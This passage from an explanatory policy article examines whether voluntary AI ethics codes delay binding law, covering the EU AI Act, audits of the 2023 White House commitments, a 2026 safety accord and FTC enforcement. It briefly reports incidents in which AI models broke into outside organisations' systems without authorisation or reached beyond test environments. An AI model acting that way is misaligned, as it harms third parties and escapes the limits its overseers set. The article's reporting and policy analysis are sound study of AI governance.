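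Neither study concerns AI. Their findings may be compatible, because Dana and Nadler asked about laws that would require what companies were already doing, whereas Malhotra and colleagues asked about laws that went much further. A voluntary promise could make it easier to write that same promise into law and harder to pass anything stricter. If so, the content of a company's ethics code may set the upper limit on what legislation requires.

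Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that some firms exceed the law in the hope of triggering tougher rules that would raise their rivals' costs. They also point out that American activists often press companies directly because federal legislation is slow or blocked. If no law was coming, a voluntary scheme does not displace one. In Egorov and Harstad's model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017), the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays.

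### What the public wants for AI

There is better evidence on how people want AI to be regulated, though that is a different question. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States in December 2025. Each respondent chose nine times between two hypothetical proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. The proposals varied in whether they aimed for safety or innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop the rules, and whether the rules applied nationally or internationally.

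Respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if it aimed at safety rather than innovation. They also preferred government authorities to technology firms, but this preference was only about a quarter as strong. It came from respondents in China, Germany, the UK and the US. Indians and South Africans had no significant preference, and Brazilians slightly favoured the firms. For AI in the workplace, which would include software that sorts job applications, respondents across the seven countries showed no clear preference either way.

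Compared with the first topic people saw, the preference for government was 4 points stronger on the second and 3 points stronger on the third. Those increases are about as large as the average preference, which suggests that people hardly distinguished between governments and firms at first. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint when people rated them separately. Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American emphasis on innovation and market-led governance conflicts with public opinion, including in the US. Their evidence is much stronger on safety than on who should write the rules.

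The stated preference for public rules does not show whether voluntary schemes reduce support for binding law, because the survey did not tell respondents that such a scheme was already in place. Many of the environmental activists in the earlier experiments also wanted strict laws until they heard that a whole industry had acted. A proper test would tell half the respondents that every leading AI company had signed a safety code, tell the other half nothing, and ask both about the same bill. Even that test would measure only demand for law, which legislators may ignore.

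### From the EU guidelines to the AI Act

The European Union is the obvious real-world case, because the Commission sponsored ethics guidelines and later proposed a binding law. Its High-Level Expert Group published the guidelines in April 2019. That July, Ursula von der Leyen, then the nominee for Commission president, promised AI legislation within her first 100 days in office. Her Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than a year after her deadline. Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024.

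One reading is that the guidelines prepared the law by helping to find gaps for it to fill. More than 350 organisations tried out the group's checklist and sent comments. Drawing on this feedback, the White Paper reported that existing law already covered some of the requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight.

The content of the Act supports this reading. Most of the guidelines' seven requirements for trustworthy AI reappear among the Act's duties for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists CV-sorting software as one such system.

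| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Treatment in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Makers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them |
| Technical robustness and safety | Duties on risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training data; privacy stays mainly with the GDPR |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions for high-risk systems; a separate duty to tell people when they are dealing with AI |
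| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data; inclusive design left mostly to voluntary codes |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Left mostly to voluntary codes |
| Accountability | Technical documentation and assessment before sale, with fines for violations |

Five of the seven requirements became substantial duties, one partly did, and one stayed largely voluntary. Most of these duties apply only to high-risk AI systems, whereas the guidelines addressed all AI systems. In 2023 the European Parliament proposed an article that would have applied general principles, modelled on the guidelines, to every AI system. The final Act moves them to a recital, an introductory passage that creates no duties, and describes them as non-binding.

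Some of the red lines that Metzinger argued for unsuccessfully in 2019 also entered the AI Act. According to the European Commission, bans on social scoring and on real-time biometric identification by police in public places took effect in February 2025, although the second ban has exceptions. The Act does not cover military AI, including the autonomous weapons on Metzinger's list.

On Metzinger's reading, by contrast, the ethics debate gave industry more time without binding law. Three years passed between the Commission's announcement of the guidelines and its proposal for a law, and the expert group postponed its own discussion of legislation to finish the guidelines.

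The ethics work probably delayed binding law somewhat, but three years is too high an estimate. The Commission that ordered the guidelines was near the end of its term, and a bill proposed in late 2018 would have had little chance of passing before the May 2019 parliamentary election. As a rough comparison, the Commission took two and a half years to get from opening a consultation on the GDPR in July 2009 to proposing it in January 2012, even though there were no ethics guidelines in between and it had an older law to build on.

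Wagner predicted that the EU would act only once violations had become frequent and widely known, but this did not come true for the Act as a whole. Von der Leyen promised legislation three months after the guidelines appeared, before anyone could have documented many violations. The prediction better fits the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, which the EU added in 2026. It followed a public outcry that January over images people had made with xAI's chatbot Grok.

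Still, the European case cannot show what would have happened without the guidelines. Comparing it with other countries does not help much, because nearly every major government endorsed AI principles at around the same time. China published principles in 2019 and had binding rules on recommendation algorithms by 2022. The United States also endorsed principles in 2019, but had no comprehensive federal AI law when the EU adopted its own. Since all three had voluntary principles, the principles alone cannot explain why only two of them legislated. The comparison does rule out the strongest version of Wagner's thesis, that ethics reliably prevents binding law.

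### The Digital Omnibus

Once the Act was in force, its opponents no longer needed to appeal to ethics to argue for delay. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, part of a package to simplify EU digital rules, and Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2026. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, it postponed them from August 2027 to August 2028.

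The arguments for postponement were about competitiveness and simplification. Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, had argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that heavy regulation was holding back European technology companies. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission added that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were not ready. Proponents said openly that the law cost too much or came too soon, and none of their arguments relied on companies' ethical conduct.

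Industry can evidently win a delay of 16 months without any ethics-washing. This does not show that the ethics initiatives of 2018 and 2019 caused no delay, because they came at an earlier stage. Before a bill exists, opponents have no compliance costs or deadlines to attack, and a voluntary alternative may be their best argument. If ethics-washing does delay law, it probably does so mostly at that early stage, when a delay is also hardest to detect.

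The Act has its own voluntary scheme, the AI Pact, through which the European Commission invites companies to comply with the Act's key obligations early. This avoids the vagueness Wagner criticised in the 2018 plan, because the obligations are already in a statute with a start date. But the Omnibus postponed that date for the high-risk duties, so nobody can enforce them under the Act for another year or more, even against a company that promised to meet them early.

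## Do companies keep AI promises that nobody enforces?

An ethics code works only if it changes people's decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, does this for people who write software. Hagendorff later relied on their result to argue that ethics guidelines rarely change what developers do.

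### An experiment with software developers

The researchers recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience. Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

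All the participants then worked through 11 short dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions on a programmers' forum. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. In one dilemma, they could copy data to a personal hard drive and continue at home, or stay late at work. Of the 29 students who had seen the code of ethics, 27 chose to stay late, as did 32 of the 34 who had not seen it.

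The code made no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 dilemmas, for students or professionals. Leaving out two students who had barely looked at the code did not change the result.

This is an early result from small groups, and it is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. On a dilemma about collecting user data, 52 per cent of the students who had seen the code chose one of the options, compared with 35 per cent of the others. With about thirty students in each group, chance can easily produce a gap that wide. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered, so the experiment measured what a written code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Earlier experiments in other fields had mixed results, and several found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code.

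Knowing about a real scandal may have influenced students more than the code of ethics did. One dilemma resembled the Volkswagen emissions affair, in which engineers wrote software to cheat pollution tests. Nineteen students recognised the story, and none of them would have written the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to write it. The researchers did not assign this knowledge at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

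### The 2023 White House commitments

Researchers cannot randomly assign companies to make promises, so the evidence comes from checking afterwards whether companies kept the promises they made. The best evidence concerns eight voluntary commitments that the Biden administration obtained from seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in July 2023. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

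The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangers, to label AI-generated images and sound, and to report publicly on what their models can do. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) describes these commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered substantially the same issues.

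Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, each taken from the original wording. They searched what the 16 companies had published about themselves up to the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question. They agreed 76 per cent of the time, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

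The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83 per cent), followed by Anthropic (80 per cent) and Google (77 per cent). Apple scored lowest, with 13 per cent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17 per cent and eleven scores of zero. (Wang and colleagues also give an average of 22.9 per cent, but the average cannot exceed 21 per cent with eleven zeros and a top score of two-thirds.) Some of those eleven hardly develop models of their own, so the promise made little sense for them. The next lowest average was 34 per cent, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Companies did best on labelling AI-generated content, with an average of 92 per cent, but those that make no images or sound received full marks for it.

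A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence. Only one of the eight commitments required the companies to publish anything, and a company that protects its model weights well has good reason not to explain how. The scoring could also be generous. Meta earned the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

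The scores also don't measure whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies report their models' capabilities, which they would do anyway to sell the models. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent and the eight that joined in September averaged 45 per cent, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices fitted the commitments better.

Nobody set up a mechanism to monitor the commitments or tell the public how companies were carrying them out, so outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has kept a promise. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies making such promises publish a report on what they have done about each one, for example after six months.

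### A "morally binding" accord

Three years after the first commitments, the White House asked for voluntary promises again. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

Before the accord, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems without authorisation, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta and OpenAI had also disclosed tests in which their models reached beyond the test environment.

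webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the accord's wording. Each company undertakes to put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls monitor the model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, especially where cyberattacks and biological or chemical threats are concerned, and ensure that it does not hack into systems.
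2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that does none of this. Trump called it "morally binding". He argued that the companies' survival was at stake and that they would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

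On legislation, the accord says that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps", whereas the 2023 document said that new laws would be necessary. The threat of legislation, or "shadow of hierarchy", had therefore weakened. Like the European Commission's 2018 plan, the accord does not say what would trigger legislation.

Opponents in the Senate blocked a bill on mandatory reviews the same day. Critics could cite the timing as evidence that the accord displaced binding rules, but the bill might have failed without any accord. Trump had already promised that day not to support calls for "guardrails".

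Trump had also said he would name someone to oversee the agreement. In early October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that by early December the companies had agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month and had set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

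These deadlines had not yet passed, so it was too early to say whether the companies had kept their word. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) pointed out in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already taking some of these measures in some form, or had promised to. Even full compliance might therefore show little about the accord's influence.

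### The accord against Wagner's six criteria

Wagner's criteria for telling a serious framework from a decorative one can be applied to the accord. The verdicts are this reference's own.

1. Participation by all relevant stakeholders: not met. The accord bears the signatures of the president and six company leaders. Mark Zuckerberg said the leaders had drafted the principles, and the companies will meet among themselves to update them. The text gives no role to users, employees or the organisations whose systems the models entered.
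2. External and independent oversight: partly met. The third layer requires it, and Wagner did not insist on a public overseer. But the accord does not say who is qualified to audit, or what the company must let an auditor see. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls this part of the deal a loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance and would probably profit from a stricter rule, but the question is a fair one.
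3. Transparent procedures: not met. The findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to publish them.
4. A stable list of standards with a justification: not met so far. The recent incidents explain the attention to hacking, but the text does not explain why it omits bias and privacy, which the 2023 commitments covered. The companies can also revise the standards themselves. That is sensible for a fast-moving technology, but it allows them to relax a standard that has become inconvenient.
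5. No replacement of fundamental or human rights: undecided. The accord takes no existing right away from anyone. It does serve, for now, in place of legislation that might have created new ones. In Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the accord means that the United States "will stick to a self-regulatory framework".
6. A clear relationship to existing law: not met. The text mentions only laws that might come later. It does not say, for example, whether a company must tell the authorities if an audit uncovers something illegal. The 2023 commitments did slightly better, since they stated that they were consistent with existing law and would last until regulation replaced them.

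This framework is thin by Wagner's standard, but the companies could improve it without Congress. Publishing the audit reports would largely meet the third criterion, and the standards due in January could meet the fourth. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared eight days before the accord, proposes a more demanding outside audit. Independent evaluators would have the kind of access an employee has to a developer's systems, staff and documents, and would publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

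The accord does have one strength that Wagner's list does not measure. An outsider can fairly easily check whether a company has hired an auditor or set up a board committee, because these are specific acts. It is harder to check a promise such as "advancing privacy", which was part of the 2023 commitments.

### The case for voluntary rules

The administration's main argument is that binding rules would slow an industry in which the United States is competing with China. Trump said there would be no "second place". Robles (2026), in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, reports that the vice president would also rather work with AI companies than regulate them. House Speaker Mike Johnson described the accord as a statement of standards that "sets forth expectations".

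Companies may also keep safety promises for commercial reasons. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, said that safety "is how trust is earned", as Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. A company whose product breaks into other people's computers will lose customers, so it has its own reasons to prevent that. Wang and colleagues, who do not generally defend voluntary schemes, accept that such schemes let companies try different methods and use the same one across countries with different laws.

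Huang's argument depends on customers finding out about failures, and on managers listening to their staff before failures happen. The companies did disclose the hacking incidents. But Basu writes that on the day of the signing, *The New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one in the accord's second layer is not much use if executives can ignore it.

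David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies that signed the accord were "accepting responsibility". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start" and said that how to address the risks was "still under discussion". Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet, wanted legal liability and regulation instead.

The administration also has a conflict of interest in judging the industry. The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who signed the accord, and his wife gave $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump. It also cites a poll from that September in which 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

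Companies do sometimes hold back their own work when no law requires it. The day before the signing, OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Anthropic went further two months later. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would start in January, and the company would use the time to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision.

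Anthropic was preparing to go public at a valuation that could exceed $2 trillion, so six weeks without progress on its next large model is a real sacrifice. That is hard to dismiss as ethics-washing, even if a reputation for caution also has commercial value.

But the delay probably gives the public very little extra time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues during the delay, and a pause at one company does not stop its competitors. Wang and colleagues expect voluntary measures to work less well when they need several companies to act together, and slowing down is one of those measures. A law could require every company to wait, so that none would fall behind the others by waiting.

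### Can consumer law enforce a promise?

A voluntary promise can have some legal force once a company makes it to customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices even if the company has broken no other law. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

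The FTC has used this power against technology companies for years. In 2015 it took action against Nomi Technologies, which tracked shoppers through their phones. Nomi's privacy policy had promised that people could opt out in the shops, but they could not. No federal law required Nomi to offer that choice, but the company had to be truthful about what it promised.

An industry's own code can also matter in FTC enforcement. In 2012, Google paid $22.5 million to settle FTC charges over tracking users of Apple's Safari browser. One allegation was that Google had misrepresented its compliance with an advertising industry code. The FTC could seek a penalty because Google was already under an order from an earlier case. For a first deception, the FTC usually cannot impose a fine and instead obtains an order, which exposes the company to fines if it violates it.

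The accord would be hard to enforce this way as written, because nobody can easily prove that a company's internal controls are not "robust". But according to the text, the four layers will give customers and the public confidence in the technology, so a signatory could not easily maintain that the accord was never meant for customers. If a company advertised that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no audit had taken place, the FTC could pursue that specific false statement. State attorneys general could bring similar cases under their own consumer laws.

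The FTC is already investigating AI companies. CBS News wrote in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October and was reportedly seeking documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models.

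The investigation began in the summer, before the companies signed the accord, so it did not start as an attempt to enforce the accord. It does show that AI companies that make voluntary promises are also subject to existing law. But this law punishes false statements and does not require a company to promise anything. A company that makes detailed safety commitments gives the FTC more to check than one that makes none, so its lawyers may well advise it to make its next commitments vague.
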